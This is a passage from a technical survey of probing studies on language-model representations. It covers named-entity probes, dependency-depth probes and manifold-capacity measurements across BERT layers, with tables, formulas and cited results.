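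A name's rarity did not explain whether it worked. In a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, "Facebook" did better than "Microsoft", although only "Microsoft" occurred in the fine-tuning data. The way BERT splits words may matter in some cases. For example, it splits "Tobey" into "To" and "bey", and the first piece looks like a preposition.

*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, takes this brittleness as a sign that the model has no general concept of a named entity, despite its high scores on entity probes. That seems too strong, because none of the four tasks requires identifying entity types, and the vectors for two names could encode "person" equally well but differ in other ways that affect coreference. Choosing the worst of 50 replacements also exaggerates the typical effect. The entity-switching results, which are more relevant, show a category that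 covers many names well and others less reliably.

### Why linear probes fell short

The linear probe of Liu and colleagues labelled parts of speech nearly as well as the best dedicated tagger that used no pretrained contextual vectors, but it was well behind on entity types.

| Task | Linear probe on ELMo | Best dedicated system |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.26 | 97.96 |
| Entity types | 82.85 | 91.38 |

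The difference in scoring explains some of this, because one wrong token can make a whole name count as wrong. But the probe is also further behind on entities in relative terms. Its distance from a perfect score is about a third larger than the dedicated system's on parts of speech, and twice as large on entities.

As with grammatical errors, the vectors may lack the information, or a linear probe may be too weak to extract it. Liu and colleagues tested both explanations with stronger probes on ELMo's vectors. One was the multilayer probe they also used on grammatical errors. Another, a recurrent probe made of a 200-unit LSTM followed by a linear classifier, could also use the vectors of earlier words. The two had about the same number of parameters, so the recurrent probe should have done clearly better if the vectors mainly lacked context.

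On entity types, the multilayer probe scored 87.19, over four points above the linear probe. The recurrent probe scored about the same as the multilayer one, so access to the other words' vectors didn't help beyond the added capacity. A much larger network, a two-layer bidirectional LSTM with a hidden layer on top, reached 90.05. Adding only a hidden layer to the linear probe closed 60% of the gap between it and this network. On a syntactic task, predicting the type of phrase three levels above a word, the linear probe scored 67.50, the multilayer probe 78.80 and the recurrent probe 84.96, so access to the other words' vectors did help there beyond the added capacity.

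Liu and colleagues conclude that the entity probe needed more capacity. This seems to conflict with their remark elsewhere in the paper that such vectors do not capture much transferable information about entities. The experiment favours the first claim, but it doesn't rule out that the multilayer probe learned many names itself. Hewitt and Liang showed that a hidden layer greatly increases a probe's ability to memorise words, and most name tokens in the CoNLL-2003 test set also occur in training. Scores on names absent from the training set would help show whether the probe extracted entity information from the vectors or memorised the names.

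The remaining three-point gap between the multilayer probe and the largest network may reflect information missing from the individual vectors, the larger network's ability to make neighbouring labels consistent, or both. A probe that labels words one at a time can mark "New" as the start of a place and "York" as the continuation of a person. Many dedicated systems choose the labels for the whole sentence together, which prevents such combinations.

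### Finding names and typing them in generative models

*What do you learn from context?* (2019) avoids the boundary problem in several tasks by giving the probe the boundaries. It pools the frozen vectors of a marked span and trains a small network to classify the span. Scores from this design measure only how well entity types are assigned, so they are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

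Boundaries are a particular problem for left-to-right models. In "New York Film Festival", the vector for "York" contains no information about "Festival", so a probe can take "New York" for a place when the full name is an event. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the only left-to-right model, a predecessor of GPT-2, scored just 58.14 on entities. It was also the only model trained entirely on lower-case text, so that score doesn't show how much the missing context affected performance.

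Popovič and Färber tested several left-to-right models that keep capitals, using two probes with one hidden layer each. The first predicts an entity type from a token's vector. The second uses attention weights, which set how much each position draws on every earlier one, to predict the first and last tokens of a name. It uses the weights at the token after the name, because until then the name might continue. The whole name then gets the type predicted at its last token, whose vector can reflect all the words before it.

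With GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the first probe scored 71.09 on the CoNLL-2003 validation set when it had to label every token on its own. Adding the second probe raised the score to 90.47. When Popovič and Färber supplied the correct boundaries, the type read from the last token was right for about 95% of names. In these models, then, most of the difficulty is in finding where names begin and end, and the type is fairly easy to read once the model has reached the end of the name.

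The correct type can depend on a word after the name, and the probes can miss this cue. They label the name as a person in "Harry Potter is a book title" but correctly label it as a work of art in "The book is titled Harry Potter". Unfamiliar names are a bigger problem. The typing score fell to 61.08 on WNUT2017, a corpus of new and emerging names. This fits the name-swapping results, although dedicated systems also do poorly on that corpus.

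In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) trained a probe with fewer than 300,000 parameters to find where entity mentions start and end, without assigning types. For each pair of tokens, the probe multiplies the two vectors by learned weights and measures how closely the results point in the same direction. It combines these measurements with a score for whether a name ends at a given token, and outputs the probability that the span between the two tokens is a mention. GPT-3.5 supplied the training labels, using a broad definition of entities that includes concepts such as "oxidation process".

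On layer 6 of Llama 3.2 1B, the probe found 94.8% of the names in CoNLL-2003, but only 33.6% of the spans it marked were labelled as names. Most of the rest were mentions that the corpus does not count. Morand and colleagues had another language model judge a sample from two other corpora and used human judgements to correct for that model's bias. This gave precision estimates of 90.8% and 87.1%. Recall was 73.0% on OntoNotes and 42.0% on a corpus that includes pronouns and counts "the president" as a mention where the probe marks only "president".

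Probes on different left-to-right models, apart from the smallest, largely agreed about which stretches of text are entity mentions. Morand and colleagues infer that the models share a notion of an entity that emerges from language modelling. The agreement is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because all the probes learned from the same GPT-3.5 labels, which would also tend to make them agree.

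They then added a network with a hidden layer to assign types and adjusted the boundary probe to each corpus. The table shows the resulting entity-level F1 alongside the scores of Popovič and Färber.

| Model | Study | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Popovič and Färber | 85.1 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Popovič and Färber | 86.0 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Morand and colleagues | 86.8 | 81.7 |
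| Llama 3.1 8B | Morand and colleagues | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| BERT-Base | Morand and colleagues | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa-Base | Morand and colleagues | 87.3 | 85.4 |

Size makes little difference here. Llama 3.1 8B has over 70 times as many parameters as BERT-Base and does no better. BERT-Base has access to the words on both sides of a name, which probably compensates for much of its smaller size, especially on OntoNotes. All of these models score well below the best fine-tuned systems that Popovič and Färber cite, which reach 94.6 on CoNLL-2003 and 91.9 on OntoNotes.

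The boundary probe works nearly as well after the first layer as later on, whereas Popovič and Färber found types easier to read from deeper layers. The early layers may also distinguish individual entities. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) tested whether, in five left-to-right models, mentions of the same entity cluster together and apart from mentions of other entities. Measures similar to precision and recall ranged from 0.66 to 0.9, and a few directions in the early layers held most of the relevant information. Because these clusters group mentions by entity, they would separate Paris from London even though both have the same type.

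### Errors in the labels

CoNLL-2003 contains some plain mistakes. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) gives an example in which Japan is labelled as a location but China as a person. *CrossWeigh* checked the test set by hand and corrected 186 sentences, or 5.38%, to produce CoNLL++. Others published their own corrections, which did not always agree, so *CoNLL#* (2024) reconciled three corrected versions and fixed errors that all three had missed.

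OntoNotes has similar problems. *Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) describes a revision of OntoNotes that changed close to 10% of the sentences and corrected the boundaries or type of 7.59% of the names in the test set. It also reports that a 2020 revision of CoNLL-2003 corrected 7.45% of the names in the CoNLL-2003 test set.

These errors make small differences between good systems hard to interpret. If the 2020 corrections are right, a system that labelled every name correctly would match only about 92.5% of the original test names. The best fine-tuned system scores 94.6 against the original labels, so it has probably learned some of the annotators' habits, including a few of their mistakes. The errors don't explain why linear probes trail dedicated systems, since both were scored against the same labels.

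## Dependency depth: a word's place in the sentence tree

Unlike the labels so far, which sort words into kinds, dependency depth measures a word's place in the structure of its sentence. It is the number of links between the word and the root of the dependency tree. Each link joins a word to its head, the word it depends on. An article depends on its noun, and a subject depends on its verb.

### Counting the links

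*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on Hewitt and Manning's 2019 experiments, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root, where each link joins a word to its head. "Store" depends on "to", "to" on "went", "went" on "chef", and "chef" on "was", which is the root, so "store" has depth 4.

| Word | Head | Depth |
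|---|---|---|
| The | chef | 2 |
| chef | was | 1 |
| who | went | 3 |
| went | chef | 2 |
| to | went | 3 |
| the | store | 5 |
| store | to | 4 |
| was | none (root) | 0 |
| out | was | 1 |
| of | out | 2 |
| food | of | 3 |

"Store" and "was" are next to each other in the text but four links apart in the tree, because "was out of food" describes the chef, not the store.

A word's form is a much weaker clue to its depth than to its other labels. "The" occurs twice here, at depths 2 and 5, although both tokens have the same part of speech, semantic tag and entity tag. Depth can also depend on distant words. If the sentence began with "Anna said", "said" would be the root and every depth in the table would rise by one, even though nothing inside the original clause had changed.

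A word's depth can also depend on later words, which puts left-to-right models at a disadvantage. "Store" has depth 1 in "The store closed" and depth 2 in "The store manager left". A left-to-right model computes the same vector for "store" in both sentences, so no probe can predict both depths correctly from that vector.

### A squared length that approximates depth

Because depth is a number, Hewitt and Manning did not train a classifier. They looked for a matrix B that makes this approximation as close as possible:

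depth of the word ≈ ‖B**h**‖²

Here **h** is the word's vector. Each row of B yields one number, just as each row of a linear probe yields a score. The probe squares these numbers and adds them up. If B had two rows that yielded 1 and −2, the predicted depth would be 1 + 4 = 5.

B is normally square, so for the smaller BERT it has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, about 17 times as many as the linear part-of-speech probe. It probably needs far fewer, since Hewitt and Manning found no further gain beyond 64 or 128 rows when they tested a related probe for distances between words.

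Squaring the length may look arbitrary, but Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, give a geometric reason for it. Put the root at zero and make every link a step of length 1, at right angles to all other steps. Part of the chef sentence then looks like this:

- "was" = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- "chef" = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- "went" = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- "to" = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0)
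- "store" = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0)
- the second "the" = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared length of the vector for "store" is 4, which is the word's depth, while its length is 2. The squared distance between any two of these words also equals the number of links between them. Coenen and colleagues proved that every tree can be placed in space this way, and that for some trees no arrangement makes the unsquared distances equal the number of links.

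This explains the squaring of distances better than the squaring of depths. Depths alone could match plain lengths, for instance if all the words lay on a single line. Hewitt and Manning squared both because that worked better in practice.

Training adjusts B to minimise the error, which *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) writes for one sentence of s words as

(1/s) Σᵢ | depthᵢ − ‖B**h**ᵢ‖² |

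Dividing by s keeps long sentences from dominating. Because the formula uses the absolute error, a prediction four links off counts four times as much as a prediction one link off, rather than sixteen times as much, as it would with squared error.

### Depth as a number or as a class

The 2020 study of class manifolds treats each depth as a separate class, which lets it compare depth directly with the other four labels. But a classifier's training loss doesn't depend on the order of the depths. If the correct depth is 3 and the classifier gives it a probability of 20%, the loss is the same whether the other 80% goes to depth 4 or to depth 9. In Hewitt and Manning's probe, a prediction of 4 gives a loss of 1 and a prediction of 9 gives a loss of 6.

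Hewitt and Manning report two scores. Root accuracy is the share of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the root. The other score, Spearman's rank correlation, compares the order of the predicted depths with the order of the true ones. It is 1 if the orders agree and around 0 if they are unrelated. Hewitt and Manning calculate the correlation for each sentence, average it over sentences of the same length, and then average those results over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

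The invented example below shows how much the choice of measure matters. Both probes make errors on the sentence "Anna said the Paris market closed".

| | Anna | said | the | Paris | market | closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True depth | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Probe A | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe B | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Probe A puts every word one link too deep. Probe B makes a single error, but a large one, on the root.

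| Measure | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact depths correct | 0% | 83% |
| Average absolute error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Root found | yes | no |

Probe A is useless as a classifier and probe B is good, but the training loss doesn't distinguish them, and probe A does better on both of Hewitt and Manning's scores. These scores therefore measure whether the vectors encode the order of depths within a sentence, not the depths themselves, which include the extra link that "Anna said" adds to every word below it.

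A classifier's advantage is that it makes weaker assumptions. It could separate depths 1, 2 and 3 even if the vectors for depth 2 lay somewhere unexpected, as long as flat boundaries could isolate them. The squared-length probe succeeds only if all the depths fall on a single scale.

### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning ran the depth probe on Penn Treebank sentences. The position baseline in the table treats every sentence as a chain in which each word depends on the one before it. As in the part-of-speech comparison, the untrained network mixes ELMo's layer-0 vectors with random weights.

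| Vectors | Root found (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained network | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The best BERT layer misses the root in about one sentence in ten, compared with almost one in two for ELMo's layer 0. The best layers are a little above the middle of each BERT model. ELMo has only two contextual layers, but the first does almost as well as the smaller BERT.

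Hewitt and Manning conclude that ELMo and BERT embed syntax trees and the baselines do not, but the contrast is less sharp for depth. The untrained network already reaches a rank correlation of 0.75, and training adds 0.12 for ELMo. Root accuracy separates ELMo from the untrained network better, with a gap of 22 points.

Hewitt and Manning's better-known probe predicts the distance between two words, meaning the number of links on the path that joins them. It uses the same formula on the difference between their vectors:

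distance between words i and j ≈ ‖B(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)‖²

They train this B separately from the one for depth. Joining the words that the probe places closest together gives a tree whose links have no direction. Depth then determines the direction of each link, because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent. Depth alone can't recover the tree, since words at the same depth may belong to different branches.

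On BERT's larger version, the distance probe recovered 82.5% of links at layer 15 and 81.7% at layer 16. Layer 15 was the best for links but not quite the best for depth. Most later studies test only distance probes. Their results are relevant to depth because a word's depth is its distance from the root, but a depth probe might fail on different words.

### What position and word class give away

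ELMo's layer 0 identifies the root in more than half of all sentences, even though it contains no information about the other words or the word's position. The word alone is a useful clue because the root is usually a verb, many sentences have only a few verbs, and articles always lie below their nouns.

A crude rule based on word classes does about as well on the chef sentence. It ranks verbs first, then prepositions (including "out"), then nouns and pronouns, then articles. The rank correlation between this order and the true depths is 0.55, against an average of 0.56 for ELMo's layer 0. Such a close match on a single sentence is luck, but it shows that a moderate correlation requires no information about the tree. The rule fails where the structure matters, since it gives the same rank to "went" and "was", and to the first and second "the".

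Part of speech is therefore the main thing to control for. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trains a control probe for word pairs only on pairs that share a detailed part-of-speech tag. A similar test for depth would score the probe only on how it orders words with the same tag, such as two past-tense verbs in one sentence.

Position predicts depth less well. Later words tend to be deeper, but the correlation is only 0.27. The position baseline finds the root only 2.9% of the time because it always picks the first word, while the root is usually the main verb, which in English tends to follow the subject. A baseline that learned where the root usually falls in sentences of each length would probably do much better.

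Sentence length affects the training loss more than the scores. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so a probe can reduce its loss by predicting larger depths for every word in a long sentence. That doesn't improve the rank correlation, which compares words only within the same sentence.

### Nonsense words

A probe might also rely on meaning. Chefs often go to stores, so a probe could link "chef", "went" and "store" without any grammatical information. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced many of the words in sentences with invented ones and tested distance-based probes on the results. The chef sentence might become "The florb who went to the glope was out of blick". Each invented word had the same detailed part of speech as the word it replaced, so the correct tree stayed the same.

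They trained the probes on normal sentences and used the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For a probe trained to get the tree itself right, the share of links recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, but BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than the best context-free vectors.

Maudslay and Cotterell found that, with Hewitt and Manning's distance probe, the models had only a small lead over a baseline that ignores the words, even on ordinary sentences. The baseline gives the same tree to all sentences of the same length, built from the most common links between positions in the training data. On the nonsense sentences, BERT's lead in rank correlation shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 reached by linking every word to its neighbour.

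Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, since the probes may be at fault, having been trained only on meaningful text. Besides meaning, invented words also remove grammatical information. For example, "give" often takes two objects and "sleep" takes none, but a model can't have learned how many objects "glope" takes.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, kept this information. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with real words that occur elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same type of link to their head and the same types of dependents. The resulting sentences are absurd, but annotators rated 78% of the English ones they checked as grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method.

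The table shows how often a probe on a multilingual BERT found a word's correct head. The probe also predicts the direction and type of each link.

| Language | Original sentences (%) | Drop on absurd sentences (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 |

Drops were larger for a multilingual left-to-right model, from 5.4 points in Russian to 12.6 in Arabic. We can't directly compare these figures with the earlier drop of 15.4 points, because the probes and models differ. Still, they suggest that much of the earlier drop came from the invented words being unfamiliar, and that meaning plays a fairly small part. Neither study tested the depth probe, whose score might drop less because the task doesn't require matching a verb to one of several nouns.

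### Which tree?

Unlike a word's identity, its depth depends on a linguistic theory. Linguists disagree about which of two linked words is the head, and reversing a link changes which word is deeper. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared two annotation schemes. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly and places function words below them, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) makes auxiliaries and prepositions heads.

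| Word | Depth in UD | Depth in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 1 |
| has | 1 | 0 |
| chased | 0 | 1 |
| the | 2 | 3 |
| cat | 1 | 2 |
| from | 2 | 2 |
| the | 2 | 4 |
| room | 1 | 3 |

The two schemes have different roots here, and "room" is three times as deep in SUD as in UD. A probe that identifies "chased" as the root is correct only under UD. The Stanford scheme that Hewitt and Manning used places prepositions above their nouns, as in SUD, but auxiliaries below their verbs, as in UD. Across the English treebank in the comparison, the longest path from the root averages 3.48 links in UD and 5.11 in SUD.

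Kulmizev and colleagues combined the depth and distance probes to recover directed trees in 13 languages. They made the shallowest word the root, allowed links only from shallower to deeper words, and chose the tree with the smallest total distance. On multilingual BERT, the probes worked best at layers 7 and 8. At layer 7, they found the correct head about 3 percentage points more often with UD than with SUD.

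UD's advantage was largest in the languages whose trees grew most under SUD, with a correlation of 0.82. SUD probes did slightly better than UD probes on roots and their immediate dependents, but they lost accuracy faster further down the tree.

The vectors may be organised more like UD, with direct links between content words, or tall trees may be harder for the probes whatever the scheme. Parsers built by fine-tuning BERT did almost equally well on both schemes, with 89.9% of heads correct for UD and 89.6% for SUD. SUD is evidently no harder to learn when BERT's weights can be adjusted, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right for the frozen vectors.

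### Long links and deep clauses

The difficulty with depth persists in larger models. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained a distance probe and an extended version that also predicts link types on vectors from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. Both probes found fewer of the correct links when the words were further apart in the sentence and when the head was deeper in the tree. For heads at depth 10, the probes did about as well as an untrained method that used distances between the model's raw vectors. Word predictability made little difference.

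In ordinary text, deep links and long links can occur together, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated sentences that vary them separately. Adding adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lengthens the link without making it deeper. A gap of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", every subject stands right before its verb, but each clause is deeper than the one before. Accuracy also declined with depth, though it partly recovered in the final clause.

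Sentences with clauses nested in the middle set the two effects against each other. Take "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves":

| Subject and verb | Depth of the verb | Steps between them in the text |
|---|---|---|
| mouse, moves | 0 | 9 |
| cat, chases | 2 | 5 |
| fox, protects | 4 | 1 |

In such sentences the probe did better on the deeper pairs, so closeness in the text matters more than depth. The same bias toward nearby words causes errors in short sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys".

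Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes learn this bias because most links in the training data join neighbouring words. They also consider that the models may encode syntax in a curved form that a linear map distorts, or may not encode it fully. Training the probes on sentences with many long links would test the first explanation.

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) broke down their probes' results by type of link for five models, including BERT, ModernBERT and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Links with a narrow range of words, such as those to passive auxiliaries, were the easiest to recover. Links between clauses were among the hardest. Rarity doesn't explain this, since clauses introduced by words like "because" are about as common in the data as passive auxiliaries, yet the probes recovered their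 links far less often.

Such errors are especially damaging for depth. In "The cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", the whole second clause attaches to the first through the link between "burned" and "forgot". If a probe attaches "forgot" to "cookies" instead, all seven words of that clause are one link too deep in the recovered tree.

Three properties explained about 74% of the variation in accuracy between link types in BERT: the average distance between the words, the spread of those distances, and how much the heads differ in meaning. Accuracy was lower for types whose heads differed more in meaning. Vigneaux and colleagues take this as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax. The result is a correlation across 42 English link types, but it fits the evidence that these probes depend partly on particular words.

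### What the probe reads besides the tree

If a probe's output were a pure count of links, every pair of directly linked words would be a squared distance of 1 apart. Coenen and colleagues found in 2019 that the average ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 in BERT, depending on the type of link. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for a pattern in such deviations. They trained distance probes on 13 left-to-right models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and tested them on three kinds of question:

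- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

In all three kinds of question, one link joins the subject of the embedded clause ("him" or "he") to its verb. But in every model, at most layers, the probe's distance between these two words was larger in the second kind than in the first, and smaller in the third than in the first. The word "to" could explain the increase because it separates the two words, but not the decrease, since the words are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate".

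Chen and Chin propose an explanation from phase theory, a part of Chomskyan grammar that divides sentences into domains, which the grammar completes one at a time. On their account, "he" and "ate" share a completed domain that the other two questions lack, and this brings the two words' vectors closer together. A simpler possibility is that the vectors reflect agreement between "he" and a tensed verb.

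To test this, they left the sentence unchanged and replaced only the model's vector for the main verb, for example replacing the vector for "expect" with the one for "think". Phase theory predicts that this swap should move the embedded subject and verb closer together and "what" and the embedded subject farther apart, and that the reverse swap should do the opposite. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models.

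This rules out agreement as the whole explanation for those eight models, because the words of the embedded clause stayed the same. It is weaker evidence for phases, because the vector for "think" probably also encodes what kind of clause tends to follow, and that information alone might shift the later vectors. Chen and Chin treat phase theory as one possible explanation.

They also leave open whether the models' behaviour depends on this structure. They cite *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, which found across 32 models that the accuracy of syntax probes did not predict how well a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

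## How separable the five kinds of class are in BERT

Probing scores for the five labels are hard to compare because they use different measures: accuracy for parts of speech, F1 over whole names for entity types, and rank correlation for dependency depth. In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, Mamou and colleagues put all five on one scale. They treated the vectors of all tokens with the same label as a cloud, or class manifold. They then calculated the manifold capacity, which is the number of clouds per dimension of the vector space that flat boundaries can separate. Measuring it doesn't require a trained probe.

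### Counting the classes that fit

Suppose we toss a coin for each of 33 part-of-speech tags to put it in a plus group or a minus group. We then look for a flat boundary with every token of the plus tags on one side and every token of the minus tags on the other. With hundreds of dimensions to work in, such a boundary nearly always exists. With ten, it almost never does. The change is abrupt, and it happens around a critical number of dimensions N, at which half of all random groupings are separable. For P classes,

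capacity = P / N

so a higher capacity means that the classes need less room.

Mamou and colleagues searched for N by bisection:

1. Pick a trial number of dimensions.
2. Draw 51 random groupings of the classes and count how many a flat boundary can separate.
3. If more than half are separable, try fewer dimensions. If fewer than half are, try more.
4. Stop when the share is within 0.05 of one half, or after 100 rounds.

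Thomas Cover worked out the answer for single points in 1965. Four points in a plane can be grouped in 16 ways, and a line through the origin can separate 8 of them. More generally, N dimensions are enough to separate half the groupings of 2N points, so the capacity of single points is 2 per dimension.

This also gives a lower bound for clouds. Mamou and colleagues used 50 tokens per class. If those tokens were scattered without any pattern, P classes would amount to 50P unrelated points. Setting 50P/N = 2 gives P/N = 0.04. At that capacity, 33 tags would need 825 dimensions, more than the 768 in the smaller BERT. The lowest capacity they list for parts of speech is 0.0903, which corresponds to about 365 dimensions (33/0.0903). The highest, 0.2361, comes from a BERT with extra training on parts of speech and corresponds to about 140 dimensions.

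Capacity differs from a probe's accuracy in two ways. A probe has to learn one useful distinction, such as nouns against everything else, while capacity concerns arbitrary groupings, such as nouns, modal verbs and "to" against the rest. A probe is also scored on new tokens and may get some wrong, whereas capacity has no test set and a grouping counts as separable only if every token is on the correct side.

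### Radius, dimension and correlation

The theory comes from Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, who wanted to know how well a simple readout from a population of neurons could tell objects apart. They showed how to calculate capacity from the shapes of the clouds. For a given grouping, each cloud has an anchor point, a representative point that stands in for the whole cloud when one works out the best boundary. If the other clouds move, the anchor point moves too. Averaging over many arrangements gives two quantities:

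- The radius R is the typical distance from the cloud's centre to its anchor points, relative to the centre's own distance from the origin.
- The dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points spread out.

Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020), in *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, use an approximation that works out to

1/capacity ≈ [(1 + R²D) Φ(R√D) + R√D φ(R√D)] / (1 + R²)

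where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given value. With R = 0, each cloud shrinks to a point and the capacity is 2, as it should be. The next table gives the results for some invented clouds.

| Radius | Dimension | Capacity | Dimensions needed for 33 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.054 | 610 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 0.125 | 264 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.200 | 165 |
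| 0.5 | 9 | 0.387 | 85 |

Small, flat clouds are therefore much easier to separate than large ones that spread in many directions. According to *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), capacity stays constant if R√D does. By the formula above, this is roughly true only for small radii. For example, the two middle rows both have R√D = 3, but their capacities are 0.125 and 0.200.

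The formula assumes that the clouds are placed at random, but real ones aren't. Stephenson and colleagues therefore removed the directions that the centres share before applying it, and reported the average correlation between centres separately. Higher correlation tends to go with lower capacity. Mamou and colleagues followed the same method. When they compared its results with those of the bisection search, using 20 tokens per class, the two agreed closely.

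Radius, dimension and centre correlation may not fully explain a change in capacity. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points out that the original theory described only the geometry within each class. A later version adds measures of how the classes line up with one another, including whether they vary in the same directions.

### The experiment

| Label | Classes | Source of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
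| Word | the 80 most frequent words | Penn Treebank |
| Part of speech | the 33 most frequent tags | Penn Treebank |
| Semantic tag | the 61 most frequent tags | Abzianidze and Bos's data |
| Entity type | 18 types with B and I labels, plus O | OntoNotes |
| Dependency depth | depths 0 to 21 | Penn Treebank |

Mamou and colleagues drew 50 random tokens for each class, repeated this five times and averaged the results. Because the samples are equal in size, a rare tag such as the one for "whose" counts as much as the tag for singular nouns, whereas a probe's accuracy on ordinary text depends mostly on the common tags.

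The researchers tested the smaller BERT, three models derived from it (RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT) and OpenAI's first GPT. For BERT, they collected both masked and unmasked vectors, and gave each masked vector the label of the word the model had to predict.

The first control shuffled the labels among the tokens, which brought capacity down to almost exactly the lower bound for both sets of vectors. The second was an untrained BERT with random weights. On visible words, its capacity started above the lower bound, because even random input embeddings differ from word to word, and stayed the same across layers. On hidden words, its capacity fell from layer to layer.

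### Hidden words: four labels become easier to separate

At layer 0, every masked vector contains the same mask symbol and differs only in its position in the text, so it has no information about the missing word. As the layers add context, capacity rises for words, parts of speech, semantic tags and entity types, while radius, dimension and centre correlation generally fall. Capacity for dependency depth, however, declines across the layers.

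Capacity grows by similar proportions for the four labels where it rises. Mamou and colleagues divided each capacity by its value at the first layer, so the curves show relative growth, not which label is the most separable. They suggest that the growth may be similar because BERT uses linguistic categories to predict the missing word.

The evidence more firmly supports the weaker claim that training moves the vectors for different nouns closer together in some sense. A sample of 50 singular nouns contains many different words. If their vectors lay in unrelated parts of the space, words could become separable while the capacity of the noun class stayed near the lower bound, but capacity for parts of speech also rises. Learning to fill gaps is apparently enough to produce this grouping, because the untrained model lacks it. However, the model could group similar words simply because they fit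 similar gaps, without using their part of speech as a step towards the prediction.

### Visible words: capacity falls or stays flat

With the word visible, capacity for words is highest at layer 0 and drops steeply from there. The fall is about 0.6 for words and 0.06 for semantic tags, though words also have much further to fall. (One sentence in the supplement swaps the directions for masked and unmasked words. The rest of its paragraph agrees with the main text.)

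Parts of speech also become less separable. The figures from the start of the fine-tuning experiment imply a capacity of about 0.148 at layer 0, compared with 0.0903 in the layer that Mamou and colleagues tracked, presumably the last. Separating the 33 tags would need about 223 dimensions at layer 0 and 365 in the tracked layer. Even the lower capacity is more than twice the lower bound, so the classes keep considerable structure.

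Capacity hardly changes for entity types. The radius of the clouds shrinks while their dimension and the correlation between their centres grow, and these effects roughly cancel. Mamou and colleagues interpret this as a balance between losing information about the word and gaining information from its neighbours. This fits the probing results, in which context helped much more with entity types than with parts of speech.

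Dependency depth also stays roughly flat when words are visible. Its centre correlation peaks in the middle layers, which might mean the centres of the depth classes line up there in some order. Hewitt and Manning's depth probe also worked best a little above the middle of BERT.

BERT's input already gives every word its own embedding, so words could hardly be easier to separate than they are at layer 0. The overall decline in separability therefore doesn't mean that BERT is bad at organising language. Stephenson and colleagues found the opposite trend in Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser whose input is sound. Both words and parts of speech became more separable in its later layers, although its training never used labels for either. BERT resembles this case when words are hidden, since the category is absent from the input and the model has to infer it.

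In the earlier thesis, Del Río Fernández found the same contrast between normal sentences and token prediction. The later study also reports similar trends in BERT's relatives and in GPT, so the decline is not unique to BERT.

### Words with several parts of speech

A fall in capacity for parts of speech could be just a side effect of the fall for words. Most words nearly always have the same tag, so at layer 0, where tokens cluster by word, most are already grouped by tag too. To reduce this effect, Mamou and colleagues chose 25 words that occur with at least three tags each, including "closed", "back", "cut", "up" and "half".

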